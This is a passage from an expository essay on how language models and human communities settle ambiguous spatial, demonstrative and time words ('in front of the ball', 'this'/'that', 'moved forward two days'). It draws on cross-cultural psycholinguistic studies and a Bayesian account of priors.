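# Whose readings language models adopt for ambiguous requests: the evidence from spatial and pointing words

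## What is a default reading, and when does a request need one?

A default reading is the interpretation a listener adopts when neither the words of a request nor the context decides between several. People rely on default readings without noticing, and so do language models, which answer questions, edit pictures and increasingly direct robots. The default differs between communities for some very common words, including words for place ("in front of", "left"), pointing words ("this", "that") and words for time. A model that serves many communities can act on one reading without comment, which is silent resolution, or it can point out the ambiguity, for instance by asking what the user meant.

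Suppose someone types "put the cup in front of the ball, to its right" into an image editor, or says it to a household robot. A ball has no front or right side of its own, so the listener has to assign them, usually by projecting a viewer's sides onto the ball. People do this in different ways. One convention puts the cup on the near side of the ball, to the viewer's right. Another puts it on the far side, also to the right, and a third puts it on the near side, to the left. If the robot stands across the table from the speaker and applies the first convention from its own position, the cup lands on the speaker's far side, to the left. The cup could therefore go at any of the four corners around the ball, and English grammar doesn't exclude any of them. The request also doesn't specify how far from the ball the cup should be.

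### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing detail

An expression is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, as "bat" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes this from vagueness, in which a single meaning has borderline cases, and from underspecification, in which the meaning is clear but leaves out a detail. If someone with three sisters says they are visiting "one of my sisters", the meaning is clear, but they haven't said which sister. On the table-top, "put the cup in front of the ball" is ambiguous. "Put the cup near the ball" is vague because no exact distance separates near from not near, although two centimetres is clearly near and two metres clearly isn't. "Put a cup on the table" is underspecified because any cup will do.

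Some sources draw the line between ambiguity and vagueness differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* treats vagueness as a kind of ambiguity in which a word has many possible precise meanings. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity" for both because the two so often occur together. For example, "harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a reader who has settled on emotional harm still faces borderline cases.

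A strict semanticist might deny that "in front of" is ambiguous. The word "I" refers to a different person with each speaker but has one meaning, which philosophers call context sensitivity. "In front of" could likewise have one meaning, with the viewpoint left open for context to supply. Similarly, "What is the emergency phone number?" is a clear question whose answer depends on the country. The distinction matters little to a listener who has to act, because the practical problem is the same whenever a request has a few discrete readings that lead to different actions.

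Context often settles how a request should be read. A diner who orders filet mignon doesn't ask for it to be cooked, but will complain if it arrives raw. A customer who places the same order at a butcher's shop gets raw meat and doesn't complain. The encyclopedia uses this case to show how easily people mistake a missing detail for an ambiguity. The case also shows that a default can be strong and still change completely with the setting.

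Some gaps in a request need no default. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026) describes a task as a space of possible outputs, limited by explicit constraints that the words state and implicit ones that the user intends but leaves out. An acceptable output satisfies both, so an output that breaks an implicit constraint fails even if it fits the words. For example, a speaker may picture the cup on the near side of the ball without saying so. But if a speaker says "a cup" and would take any cup, there is no implicit constraint on which cup it is, and variation does no harm.

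Other cases fall in between. A manager who says "handle the deployment" leaves the details to an engineer, though some choices would still be wrong. Some users find out what they wanted only when they see the result. The wording seldom shows which case applies. A request to put a cup "in front of the ball" might come from someone arranging a photograph or from someone who just wants the cup away from the table's edge. A request needs a default when more than one reading fits the words and the context, and the speaker would mind getting the wrong one.

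### Why speakers leave the obvious out

Speakers could close these gaps by saying more, but they mostly don't. The philosopher of language Paul Grice explained why in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He described conversation as a cooperative effort in which each party gives as much information as the exchange requires and no more. He had doubts about including "no more", since extra information might only waste time, but he noted that it can also mislead hearers, who may look for a point in it. For example, if a speaker asks for the cup "in front of the ball, I mean on the side nearer to me", a listener who already understands "in front of" that way may wonder why the speaker needed to rule out the other side.

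Requests for exact results can also leave details unspecified. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) cites a collection of 2,459 interactions in which people asked experts to write database queries. In 31.9% of these, at least one instruction needed clarification.

How much a speaker must say depends on what the listener already knows. The psychologist Herbert Clark analysed this in terms of common ground, the information that people believe they share. In *Common ground* (1996), a chapter of his book *Using Language*, Clark distinguished personal common ground, which two people build up through joint experience, from communal common ground, which people share because they belong to the same community. For example, New Zealanders take certain facts and habits for granted among themselves, and so do ophthalmologists.

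Word meanings belong to the communal kind. On Clark's account, a word has a conventional meaning only within some community. For example, biscuits in Britain can be sweet or savoury, while in America they are always savoury. An outsider who meets a piece of jargon can tell that there is something to learn, but can't tell this from familiar expressions like "biscuit" and "in front of".

People are good at judging what others know, but their estimates are biased towards what they know themselves. Clark reports a study by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss, who asked Columbia University students how recognisable various public figures would be to fellow students. The estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true rates, but students who could name a picture of General Alexander Haig thought him much more recognisable than did students who could not. If the same bias applies to word meanings, speakers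 will rarely think to spell out their default reading, because it will not occur to them that there are others.

Clark later argued in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that chatbots have no biography, hometown, profession or religion, so the only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with people is "English speakers". That community is too broad to settle what "biscuit" means. A system without a narrower community can still have defaults, but a default saves effort only when the system and the user share it. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who asks a database "What products do we sell?" and expects a list of products. A system biased towards showing every column returns the whole sales table, an alternative the user didn't know to rule out.

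Linguists have built this sharing into their theories. Stephen Levinson proposed that hearers interpret a simple expression according to its stereotype, so they take a "paper cup" to be a cup made of paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* compares his account with others and finds no agreed list of properties that make an interpretation a default. Theorists dispute whether defaults arise automatically, whether they depend on context and whether hearers reach them faster than other readings. The definition at the start of this section leaves those disputes open because it concerns only the reading a listener ends up with, which researchers can observe in both machines and people.

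### The choice of a reading as a calculation

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, gave the listener's guess a mathematical form. Their formula concerns which object a speaker is referring to; with "reading" in place of "object" it becomes:

P(reading | words, context) = P(reading) × P(words | reading, context) ÷ S

Here S is the sum of the same product over all candidate readings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The first factor is the prior, which is how common the reading is before anyone considers the particular words. The second factor is the fit, which is how likely a speaker with that meaning would be to choose those words.

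Fit depends on what else the speaker could have said. Suppose a speaker says "blue" to refer to one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Frank and Goodman assume that speakers favour words that apply to fewer objects, and weight each word by one divided by the number of objects it applies to. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each apply to two objects, so a speaker would choose "blue" half the time. For the blue circle, "circle" applies to one object and "blue" to two, so a speaker would choose "blue" only a third of the time. With equal priors, the listener should assign a probability of 60% to the blue square and 40% to the circle, since someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

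Frank and Goodman tested the formula on 745 people in the United States, recruited online. One group bet on the word a speaker would use for a given object. Another group learned only that the speaker had used a word they did not know, and bet on the object. Their bets measured the prior. The remaining participants learned the actual word and bet on the object. The measured prior alone correlated only weakly with these last bets (0.19, not statistically significant). The formula's prediction, prior times fit, correlated with them at 0.99, or at 0.87 without the cases where it predicted 0 or 100.

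"In front of the ball" is a harder case than "blue", because the alternatives give no help. A speaker who means the near side and a speaker who means the far side use the same four or five words, each as readily as the other. Let the fit be *f* for both readings and the prior for the near side be *p*. Then:

P(near | words) = *pf* ÷ (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = *p*

When a request fits both readings equally well, the listener has only the prior probability of each reading to go on. If 80% of speakers in a community mean the near side, the listener should give that reading a probability of 0.8; if 30% do, the probability should be 0.3. Only further evidence that fits one reading better than the other can change this estimate. Suppose the prior for the near side is 0.2, and the speaker has just complained that they can't reach the cup. If someone who wants it on the near side is five times as likely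 to say this, the odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, and the probability rises to about 0.56.

A listener's success depends heavily on whose usage the prior reflects. Suppose 90% of the examples a listener has met come from community A, where nine speakers in ten mean the near side, and 10% come from community B, where two in ten do. The pooled prior for the near side is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. A listener who always acts on the more probable reading will choose the near side every time, which is right for 90% of A's speakers and 20% of B's. If requests arrive in the same proportions as the examples, the overall success rate is 83%, even though most of B's requests are misread. Picking at random in proportion to the pooled prior would raise B's rate only to about 30% and lower A's to 76%. A listener who knows that the speaker comes from B and uses B's own prior to choose the more probable reading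 gets 80% of B's requests right.

Frank and Goodman had to measure their prior because they knew of no way to compute it from first principles, and all their participants lived in one country. Their result doesn't show that language models carry out this calculation internally, but the formula is still useful for interpreting what models do. When a request fits each reading equally well, a model's choices reveal its prior. If the model gives the same answer every time, they show only which reading the prior favours.

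### Where a model's prior comes from

Language models are trained in stages, and the first produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text from a very large collection. One would expect its readings to lean towards those of the people who wrote most of that text, although a sentence about a cup in front of a ball seldom records where the cup stood.

Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on human or automated preferences between answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the ability to converse as the key advance of tuned models. It also lists some forms of tuning, along with model size, among the predictors of how well a model handles meaning that depends on context. But tuning can also move the prior, because the people who write or rank the answers have default readings of their own. Comparing a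 base model with its tuned version can show at which stage a default arose. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons in *Location Not Found*, using questions that name no country, such as "When does the tax year end?"

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. A photograph supplies the camera's viewpoint and may show that one of the readings is impossible, but the ball still has no front of its own.

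Human listeners also resolve ambiguities silently, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that it is more worrying when a model does it. Their main reason is that very many people use the same system, so any tendency to favor certain readings affects all of them. They add that users tend to take a model's fluent output as final. The argument is conceptual, supported by illustrations rather than measurements, and they accept that a model must often pick one reading to be of any use.

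### Borrowed default, nobody's default or inability

An image editor that always puts the cup on the near side of the ball, to the viewer's right, may have a borrowed default, meaning that it has adopted one population's reading. To establish this, a researcher needs measurements from at least two populations and test items on which they differ. Mor-Lan and colleagues use the term "collisions" for items on which the answers coincide. If a model gives 21 as the legal drinking age in reply to a question in Indonesian, it may be giving the American answer or the correct Indonesian one, because both are 21. "To the right of the ball" has the same weakness, because two of the three conventions for the ball agree on it.

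A model can also have a default reading that no population shares. In a photograph with a single viewpoint, none of the three conventions puts the cup on the far side to the viewer's left, so an editor that regularly chose that corner would be following a default that nobody has. Blending can produce a subtler version of this mismatch. The pooled prior of 0.83 in the example above matches neither community's prior, and a model that varied its answers in that proportion would not behave like any actual group of speakers.

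A model may also give one reading because it cannot work out the other. Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish capability, what a model can answer, from propensity, what it assumes when nobody specifies. A model may know Indonesia's drinking age and still give the American one by default. Researchers can separate the two by spelling out the reading, for example "on the far side of the ball, as seen from the camera", and checking whether the model can follow it. If it cannot, its usual answer is weak evidence of any preference between readings. Without that check, an inability can be mistaken for a borrowed default, because a model that can only work from the camera's viewpoint will match any population that favours the viewer's. Information about the user or a clarifying question may correct a borrowed default. But asking "near side or far side?" does not help a model that cannot place the cup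 on the far side, because it could not act on one of the answers.

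## How do communities differ in reading "in front of" and "to the left of"?

Linguists and psychologists working in villages and university classrooms have found that communities differ in their preferred frame of reference, the coordinate system that gives a spatial word its direction. Even communities that share a frame can apply it differently to an object without a front, such as a ball. The researchers' measurements make it possible to recognise when a language model's default reading matches a particular community's.

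### One scene in three frames

Suppose a viewer faces north and sees a parked car side-on, with its bonnet pointing to the viewer's left. A ball lies just beyond the bonnet. The viewer could truthfully say that the ball is "in front of the car", "to the left of the car" or "west of the car". "In front of" refers to the car's own front, so it uses the intrinsic frame. "To the left of" refers to the viewer's left, so it uses the relative frame. "West of" refers to a fixed bearing, so it uses the absolute frame. *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question* (Levinson, 1996) uses a similar scene to show that people can switch between such descriptions without thinking that the ball has moved.

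A different movement makes each description false. If the viewer walks round to the far side of the car, the ball is to the right of the car, but still in front of it and west of it. If instead the car turns to face the other way and the ball stays put, the ball is behind the car, but still to the left of it and west of it. If the viewer, car and ball all stood on a large turntable that made a half turn, only "west" would become false.

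A relative description always involves a viewpoint as well as the two objects, and the viewpoint need not be the speaker's, as in Levinson's example "to the right of the lamp, from your point of view". Shusterman and Li instead classify frames of reference by whether the axes come from something that can move, such as a car or a person, or from stationary surroundings. Under their division, the viewer's body is just another object that can supply a front and a left.

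English speakers rarely use fixed bearings for things on a table, but some communities do so routinely. Levinson worked with speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, in Tenejapa, a mountainous part of Chiapas in Mexico. The land there slopes down roughly to the north, so "downhill" means north and "uphill" means south, even on flat ground or far from home. Someone who wants one of two cups on a table might ask for the uphill one. Tzeltal has no phrase for "in front of the tree" from a viewer's perspective. Levinson guessed that perhaps a third of all languages lack the familiar notions of left and right. His later *Spatial description in Guugu Yimithirr* (1997), named after an Australian language, also describes fixed bearings as required in many languages.

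Pederson, Danziger and colleagues (1998), in *Semantic Typology and Spatial Conceptualization*, studied these habits in conversation using a photograph-matching game. Pairs of players sat side by side with a screen between them, each with an identical set of photographs. One player described a photograph and the other had to find it. Six of the photographs showed a toy man beside a toy tree, with the man on the left in three and on the right in three.

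Players from 13 language communities took part. Dutch and Japanese players said the man was to the left or right of the tree. Tzeltal players said the tree stood downhill or uphill of the man, and speakers of Longgu, in the Solomon Islands, placed it on the seaward or inland side. These descriptions all separate the same three photographs from the other three.

Speakers of Mopan, in Belize, and Kilivila, in Papua New Guinea, didn't make this distinction. They located the tree by the man's body. In one photograph the man faces the tree from the left and in another from the right, but a Mopan speaker would describe the tree as being at his chest in both. None of the three Mopan players who gave descriptions distinguished the two photographs, and none of their partners asked which one they meant, as a Dutch partner would have had to.

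The game has limits as evidence of everyday speech. The screen kept players from pointing, which many might have preferred. For Longgu and one other language, only one pair of players supplied comparable data. But the researchers also recorded stories and ordinary conversation at their field sites, and generally found the same habits.

### Spatial words and spatial memory

Levinson's group also tested whether people remember a scene in the frame they would use to describe it. In one experiment, a participant memorised a row of three toy animals, all heading the same way. After about 45 seconds, the participant turned round to face a second table and rebuilt the row. If the animals had been heading to the participant's right, which was north, someone who remembered "right" would now make them head right, which was south, while someone who remembered "north" would make them head left.

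Of 37 Dutch participants, 95% preserved left and right on at least four trials out of five. Of 27 Tzeltal speakers, 75% preserved the compass direction by the same measure, and only two consistently preserved left and right. Tests of recognition and of reasoning about object positions gave similar results, though the Tzeltal speakers were less consistent than the Dutch throughout. Their errors clustered on the east–west axis, where Tzeltal uses one word, "across", for both directions. When Levinson's group retested half of the participants with the set-up turned by 90 degrees, the errors still fell on east and west.

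Levinson argued against the explanation that participants simply repeated a word such as "uphill" to themselves. He said that they would have had to keep this up throughout the delay, and that words could hardly explain how Tzeltal speakers, after turning round, rebuilt arrays of up to five irregular objects with the distances and angles right. He wrote in *Space in Language and Cognition* (2003), quoted in the blog post *Language thought and space II* (2009), that the dominant frame in a language "correlates with, and probably determines, many other aspects of cognition".

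The phrase "probably determines" started a long dispute. In *Turning the tables*, Li and Gleitman (2002) reproduced both ways of solving the rotation task among English speakers alone by changing the landmarks around them, and argued that language need not be the cause. They also objected that instructions as vague as "make it again" invite people to fall back on words. Levinson and colleagues replied the same year that Li and Gleitman had not properly distinguished the frames of reference and so had misread their own results.

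Bohnemeyer, Danziger and colleagues (2022) add in *Reference frames in language and cognition* that Li and Gleitman's alternative tests measure ability, while the original tests measure preference. A person who can solve a task in either frame may still have a strong habit of using one. The same distinction between capability and propensity applies to models.

Bohnemeyer and colleagues also examined 11 populations whose speakers mostly use the intrinsic frame for nearby objects or mix frames without a clear preference. Their speech gives no reason to expect either left–right or compass solutions in the memory tasks. Yet nine of the 11 populations leaned towards fixed surroundings, and none showed a general leaning towards left and right. Bohnemeyer and colleagues conclude that none of three possible explanations fits all the evidence. The first is a weak inborn preference for anchoring memory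 to the surroundings, for which earlier researchers had found signs in human infants and other great apes. The second is that people rely on left and right only in societies that have developed special habits for talking about small spaces. The third is that only the intrinsic frame is universal, and the use of other frames depends on culture and the task. These cases make it hard to treat speech as the only influence on memory, although memory still matches speech in communities whose speech has a clear preference.

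Someone carrying out a request doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that communities talk about space differently. Li and Gleitman themselves contrast groups who customarily say "to the north" of nearby things with English speakers, who usually say "to the left". Even if landscape or schooling caused the Tzeltal pattern, a Tzeltal speaker who asked for the uphill cup would still want the southern one.

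### Giving a ball a front

The intrinsic frame doesn't define a place "in front of the ball" because a ball has no front of its own, so speakers use the relative frame and assign the ball a front and sides based on a viewer's.

Put the viewer at (0,0), facing a ball at (0,2). The viewer's front points along (0,1) and the viewer's right along (1,0). To find the spot one unit in front of the ball and one unit to its right, add the ball's borrowed front and borrowed right to its position. The three projection conventions give different answers:

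| Convention | Ball's front | Ball's right | "In front and to the right" | Usual example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected | (0,−1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | English |
| Translated | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,3) | Hausa |
| Rotated | (0,−1) | (−1,0) | (−1,1) | Tamil |

Under reflection, for example, the sum is (0,2) + (0,−1) + (1,0) = (1,1). Translation moves the viewer's axes to the ball unchanged, as if the ball were a person facing the same way as the viewer. Rotation treats the ball as a person facing the viewer, so its right is the viewer's left.

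English combines the two. It uses "front" as if the ball faced the viewer, but "right" still means the viewer's own right. Levinson compares this to drawing the viewer's axes on a transparent sheet and flipping the sheet over onto the ball. He thinks other analyses are more plausible. In one, "left" and "right" come directly from the viewer's field of vision and are never assigned to the ball. The cup is at (1,1) on either account.

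Some of the languages in the last column are stronger examples than others. The linguist C. A. Hill compared Hausa, a West African language, with English in 1978 and 1982 and found that Hausa speakers prefer translation, so the object "in front" is the one farther away. But Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), citing Hill, note in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* that Hausa also permits the English-like reading, though Hausa speakers favour it less and may find it confusing.

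The evidence for Tamil is thinner. Levinson writes that a Tamil sentence about the "left side of the tree" can refer to the viewer's right, but only "on the relevant interpretation", and he gives no frequencies. A later survey by Beller and colleagues, whose own experiment is described below, mentions no previously reported case of rotation. In the photograph game, four pairs of Tamil speakers told the pictures apart by saying that the tree was to the north or the south. Rotation may well be a possible reading in Tamil, but these sources don't show that it is the usual one, so using it as the standard for a model's Tamil, as Lee and colleagues did, calls for caution.

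### Four populations, one questionnaire

Many psychologists expected reflection to be the natural choice everywhere, reasoning that people usually meet face to face and treat objects the same way. Beller, Singmann and colleagues tested this in *Turn around to have a look?* (2015) with 137 participants in Germany, 137 in the United States, 70 in China and 116 in Tonga. Each participant saw 12 overhead drawings of an observer and two objects, and for each drawing chose one of eight descriptions from the observer's position, such as "in front of" or "behind and to the left of". About half of the participants saw the objects ahead of the observer, and the rest saw them behind.

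The table gives the percentage of participants who used one convention in at least four of six drawings, when the objects were ahead and the reference object had no front:

| Preferred convention | Germany | United States | China | Tonga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected | 88 | 71 | 17 | 8 |
| Translated | 6 | 23 | 39 | 58 |
| Rotated | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| No clear preference | 6 | 5 | 36 | 27 |

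Reflection dominated in Germany and, less strongly, in the United States. Translation was the most common preference in China and Tonga. This variation is a serious problem for the idea of a natural default and for tests that assume one. Beller and colleagues point out that some language tests for children assume reflection, although an American study from 1972 had found that about a quarter of English-speaking children preferred translation. Such a test would wrongly count those children as failing to understand "in front of".

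The preferences don't simply follow language families. German and English are closely related, yet translation was more than twice as common among the Americans as among the Germans. A single set of proportions fitted both the Mandarin and Tongan groups, though their languages are unrelated. Beller and colleagues conclude that the preference is a convention among speakers, not part of the words' meaning. On this view, a user's language is a clue to their reading, but two communities with the same language could have different defaults. It remains unknown why a community settles on one convention.

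The samples are narrow. The Chinese participants all studied at one university in Shanghai. The Tongans were high-school pupils with an average age of 16, and about a quarter of their answers fitted none of the conventions. Some of these pupils seem to have described where an object was relative to the observer, ignoring the other object. The drawings from above could also have affected the answers, although a follow-up with photographs gave the same results for German speakers.

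When the objects lay behind the observer, the four populations largely agreed. If the viewer stays at (0,0), still looking along (0,1), and the ball moves to (0,−2), most participants' answers would put "in front and to the right" at (1,−1), between the ball and the viewer's back, on the viewer's right. This pattern made up 89% of the relative answers in Germany, 97% in the United States and 84% in China and Tonga.

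Psychologists had expected people to imagine turning round and then apply their usual convention. A German who favours reflection would then have put the cup at (−1,−1), because right and left swap when the viewer turns. Beller and colleagues suggest that people project backwards without turning. Someone who prefers translation can carry the viewer's axes back to the ball unchanged, so that the ball's front points towards the viewer. Someone who prefers reflection can treat the near side as the front, as usual, and keep the viewer's right. Both put the cup at (1,−1), so a question about objects behind the viewer can't show whether a model follows the German or the Tongan convention, though a question about objects ahead can.

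### Variation inside a community

A person's reading also changes with the object and the wording. When the reference object in Beller and colleagues' drawings had a front of its own, some participants switched to the intrinsic frame. The researchers estimated the rate of switching at 2% for Germans, 11% for Americans and 27% for the Chinese and Tongan groups. Whether the object was alive made no difference, although they had expected more intrinsic descriptions for living things than for lifeless ones.

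Small changes in grammar can decide the frame of reference. In English, "at the chair's left" refers to the chair's own left side, while "to the left of the chair" can mean either the chair's left or the viewer's. If the chair faces the viewer, these are opposite sides. Most requests lack such a grammatical cue, so the listener has to judge whose left the speaker means.

Hill found that English-speaking adults often switch from reflection to translation when things are moving, and say that the object farther along the path is "in front". An English speaker could therefore use "in front of the ball" for the near side of a ball on a table and for the far side of a ball they are walking towards.

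People who give instructions change frames of reference from one sentence to the next. In *Reference-Based Manipulation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 12 people built scenes in virtual reality by speaking and gesturing freely. They believed an intelligent system was responding, but a hidden operator carried out their 903 instructions. One participant asked the system to move an object "onto the black box", then to move three boxes "closer to me", and then to "drop it to ground". The first command relies on an object, the second on the speaker's body, and the third on the surroundings. Participants often switched in this way without signalling it.

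Many of these switches do no harm, since commands like "drop it to ground" have only one sensible reading. Commands like "put it to the right of the table" are harder, because "right" could mean the table's right or the user's. He and colleagues judged the frame ambiguous in 10.2% of the operations that referred to something else in the scene. When participants didn't state the frame, they tended to expect the system to work out "right" from the way they were facing. The study was small and all the participants were between 19 and 27, so the percentages may not hold for other users. Even so, the results give little reason to assume that the frame of one command carries over to the next.

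### When the default is a distribution

None of the four populations was unanimous about objects ahead of the viewer, so a community's default can't be a rule that every member follows. The default is better treated as the prior probability of each reading.

Beller and colleagues' estimates for objects ahead of the viewer can supply such priors if people understand these words the way they use them. Reflection and rotation both place "in front of the ball" on the near side. Their combined shares give the near side a probability of about 90% in the German group, 75% in the American group and 36% in the Chinese and Tongan groups. A system that always chose the near side would interpret most Germans correctly but misread about one in four Americans and most people in the other two groups.

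"To the right of the ball" is much less ambiguous. Reflection and translation both place the object on the viewer's right, and together they account for at least 98% of relative answers in the German and American groups and 88% in the other two. So people in the same community can almost all read one phrase the same way but disagree about another.

The same overall percentages can also arise either because people differ from one another or because each person's answers vary. Most of the Americans were consistent but disagreed with one another, with 71% clearly preferring reflection and 23% translation. A system that learned an American user's convention would usually interpret that person's next request correctly. In the Chinese and Tongan groups, many individuals varied from one drawing to the next. On average, a participant's most frequent convention fitted 92% of their answers in the American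 group but only 67% in the Tongan group, so a Tongan user's last reading would be a less reliable guide to their next one.

Anyone describing a community's default therefore needs to state the phrase, the kind of scene and the share of people who follow it. For objects in view, "the German default" can reasonably mean reflection, since nearly nine in ten of the German participants preferred it. This evidence gives much less support for a "Chinese default". Translation was the most common preference among the Shanghai students, but only 39% had it, and almost as many had no clear preference.

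## How do communities differ in reading "this", "that" and words for time?

A speaker can avoid "in front of" by pointing at a cup and saying "that one". "That" is a demonstrative, a word that picks out an object by where it is relative to the people talking. All languages have demonstratives, but the number varies. English has two ("this" and "that"), as does Mandarin (*zhè* and *nà*). Japanese (*kono*, *sono*, *ano*), Korean (*i*, *geu*, *jeo*) and Spanish (*este*, *ese*, *aquel*) have three. According to surveys cited in *Spatial communication systems across languages reflect universal action constraints* (Coventry, Gudde and colleagues, 2023), about half of the world's languages have two terms and roughly 40% have three.

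Spanish and Japanese each have three demonstratives, but they use them differently. Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, cite a 1999 account by the linguist Holger Diessel, in which Spanish *ese* marks a middle distance and Japanese *sono* marks nearness to the listener. Suppose two people sit at opposite ends of a long table, with a cup beside each of them and a third in the middle. On Diessel's account, a Spanish speaker who uses *ese* means the middle cup, while a Japanese speaker who uses *sono* means the listener's. An English speaker would say "that cup" for either, so anyone translating the request into Spanish or Japanese has to work out which cup the speaker meant.

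### Speaker or conversation

Linguists disagree about what determines a speaker's choice between demonstratives such as "this" and "that". Some say it depends on distance from the speaker's body, with "this" used for near things and "that" for farther ones. Others say it depends on both people in the conversation and the space between them. Konstanze Jungbluth, for example, argued that Spanish speakers sitting side by side choose by distance, but that speakers facing each other use *este* for everything in the space they share and *aquel* for anything outside it.

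If the listener walks to the other end of the table while the speaker and the cup stay put, the speaker's word should stay the same on the first view but could change on the second. In *Demonstratives in Spatial Language and Social Interaction*, Diessel and Coventry (2020) reviewed the research and concluded that demonstratives have both spatial and social foundations, but this leaves open how much each contributes to an ordinary choice between "this" and "that".

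### The memory game

Coventry's group disguised its experiment on "this" and "that" as a memory test, because people may start to think about their choice of words if they know a researcher is studying it (Gudde, Griffiths and Coventry, 2018, *The (Spatial) Memory Game*). The experimenter puts a disk with a coloured shape on one of the dots along a table. The participant, told that the study is about how language affects memory for locations, points at the disk and names it in three words, such as "this black cross". From time to time the experimenter asks where a particular shape last was, to keep up the pretence.

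Coventry and colleagues played this game with 914 people in 29 languages and analysed the answers of 874. They excluded anyone who guessed the purpose or admitted to choosing demonstratives unnaturally. The table was usually 325 cm long, and the disks appeared in three distance bands:

- 25 or 50 cm from the participant, within reach
- 150 or 175 cm away, out of reach of both people
- 275 or 300 cm away, within the experimenter's reach if they sat opposite

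The experimenter sat beside the participant for half of the 36 trials and opposite for the other half.

Every language had a term that people used mainly for objects within reach and another that they used mainly for objects beyond it. On average, 74% of the uses of the "this" term were for objects in the near band, 18% for objects in the middle band and 8% for objects in the far band. Because each band had the same number of trials, a listener who hears "this" at such a table, and has no other clue, should infer that the object is within the speaker's reach with a probability of about 74%.

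The sharp drop after the near band suggests that reach matters more than distance itself. This experiment can't separate the two because the bands were a metre apart, but earlier experiments with English speakers did. When participants pointed with a tool that extended their reach, they also used "this" for objects farther away.

The listener's position had much less influence than distance. On a measure of effect size where anything above 0.14 counts as large, distance scored 0.24 across all the languages and the listener's position less than 0.001. Position had a small but detectable effect in eight languages. Speakers of Japanese, Korean, Finnish, Georgian and Lithuanian changed their choice of word for objects in the far band when the experimenter sat within reach of those objects. Speakers of Mandarin, Italian and Bulgarian used their "this" term more in the middle band when the experimenter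 sat opposite. Castilian Spanish was not among the eight, which counts against Jungbluth's account, at least for this task.

The results also complicate the textbook description of *sono*. Japanese speakers tended to use it in the middle band, where neither they nor the experimenter could reach the disk. Korean speakers tended to use *jeo*, their term for distant things, in the same band. A translator who matched the two languages' middle terms would therefore often choose a word that Korean speakers don't prefer.

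The game's results may understate the social role of demonstratives. The experimenter had just put the disk down and was always paying attention to it, so participants never needed a demonstrative to redirect someone's gaze, which some linguists consider one of the main functions of these words.

In all 29 languages, speakers of the same language differed significantly in their choices. Coventry and colleagues contrast this with the broad agreement on how to use words such as "in" and "on". They suggest that speakers differ because some take the listener's point of view more readily than others, and some use a word like "that" as a neutral term for objects at any distance. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) found the same variation in how 320 English and Chinese speakers interpret demonstratives. Earlier comparisons of languages had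 relied on three to six speakers each, so some of the differences they reported may have been differences between individuals.

### "Moved forward two days"

People can disagree much more sharply about time words. In 1998, Matthew McGlone and Jennifer Harding told English speakers that next Wednesday's meeting had been "moved forward two days" and asked what day it was now on. Some people answer Friday and others Monday. Feist and Duffy (2023), in *To each their own*, review the usual explanation that English speakers picture time in two ways. If they imagine themselves travelling towards the future, as in "we're approaching the deadline", forward means later. If they imagine events travelling towards them, as in "the deadline is approaching", forward means earlier, because that is the direction the events are moving in.

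Later experiments showed that context can change people's answers. Lera Boroditsky found that participants who had just imagined moving towards an object were more likely to say Friday, while those who had imagined an object moving towards them were more likely to say Monday. Boroditsky and Ramscar (2002), in *The Roles of Body and Mind in Abstract Thought*, found similar shifts among air travellers and people waiting in a lunch queue. The day of the week can also matter. In *The Effects of Day of the Week on Temporal Ambiguity Resolution*, 53% of the English speakers questioned on a Monday answered Friday, compared with 71% of those questioned on a Friday. Without such context, the answers are close to evenly split. Stickles and Lewis (2018), in *Wednesday's Meeting Really Is on Friday*, pooled the English experiments and found that about 54% of people answered Friday.

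The even split turned out not to be universal. Bender, Beller and Bennardo (2010), in *Temporal Frames of Reference*, asked people in four countries about events that had been "moved forward", each in the local language. Bender, Rothe-Wulf and colleagues (2012), in *Moving Forward in Space and Time*, then set the answers about future events beside the spatial answers that Beller's group had collected in the same countries:

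| Percentage of participants | Germany | United States | China | Tonga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Forward" means later | 10 | 50 | 4 | 56 |
| "Forward" means earlier | 90 | 50 | 96 | 44 |
| "In front of" means the far side | 11 | 23 | 44 | 73 |

A system that has learned how a user reads "in front of" can't infer from that how the same person reads "moved forward". If people used the same system for time as for space, those who place "in front of the ball" on the far side would also move a meeting further into the future. The German figures fit this pattern, but the Chinese figures don't, since 44% of Chinese participants put the front on the far side of an object and only 4% moved the event to a later date. Bender and colleagues also compared individual English speakers' answers about space and time and found no close link.

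Feist and Duffy report that over 80% of Swedish speakers chose Friday, although Swedish and German are related. Dutch speakers in Belgium were about evenly split, while 74% of those in the Netherlands chose Monday.

Some of this variation comes from the translation. The Belgian and Dutch studies used different phrases for "moved forward", so differences between their results can't be attributed to country alone. Speakers of Swiss German heard one of two phrases that both translate as "moved forward", and 59% chose Monday with one and 89% with the other. Among Mandarin speakers, the share choosing Monday fell from 87% to 41% when the question said only that the meeting had "moved", without "forward". In *The Influence of Event Valence and Emotional States on the Metaphorical Comprehension of Time*, most Chinese participants preferred the later date, which may also be due to the wording. The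 experiments therefore measure how people read a particular phrase, and the results don't necessarily apply to everything they say about time.

### A meeting that only one person attends

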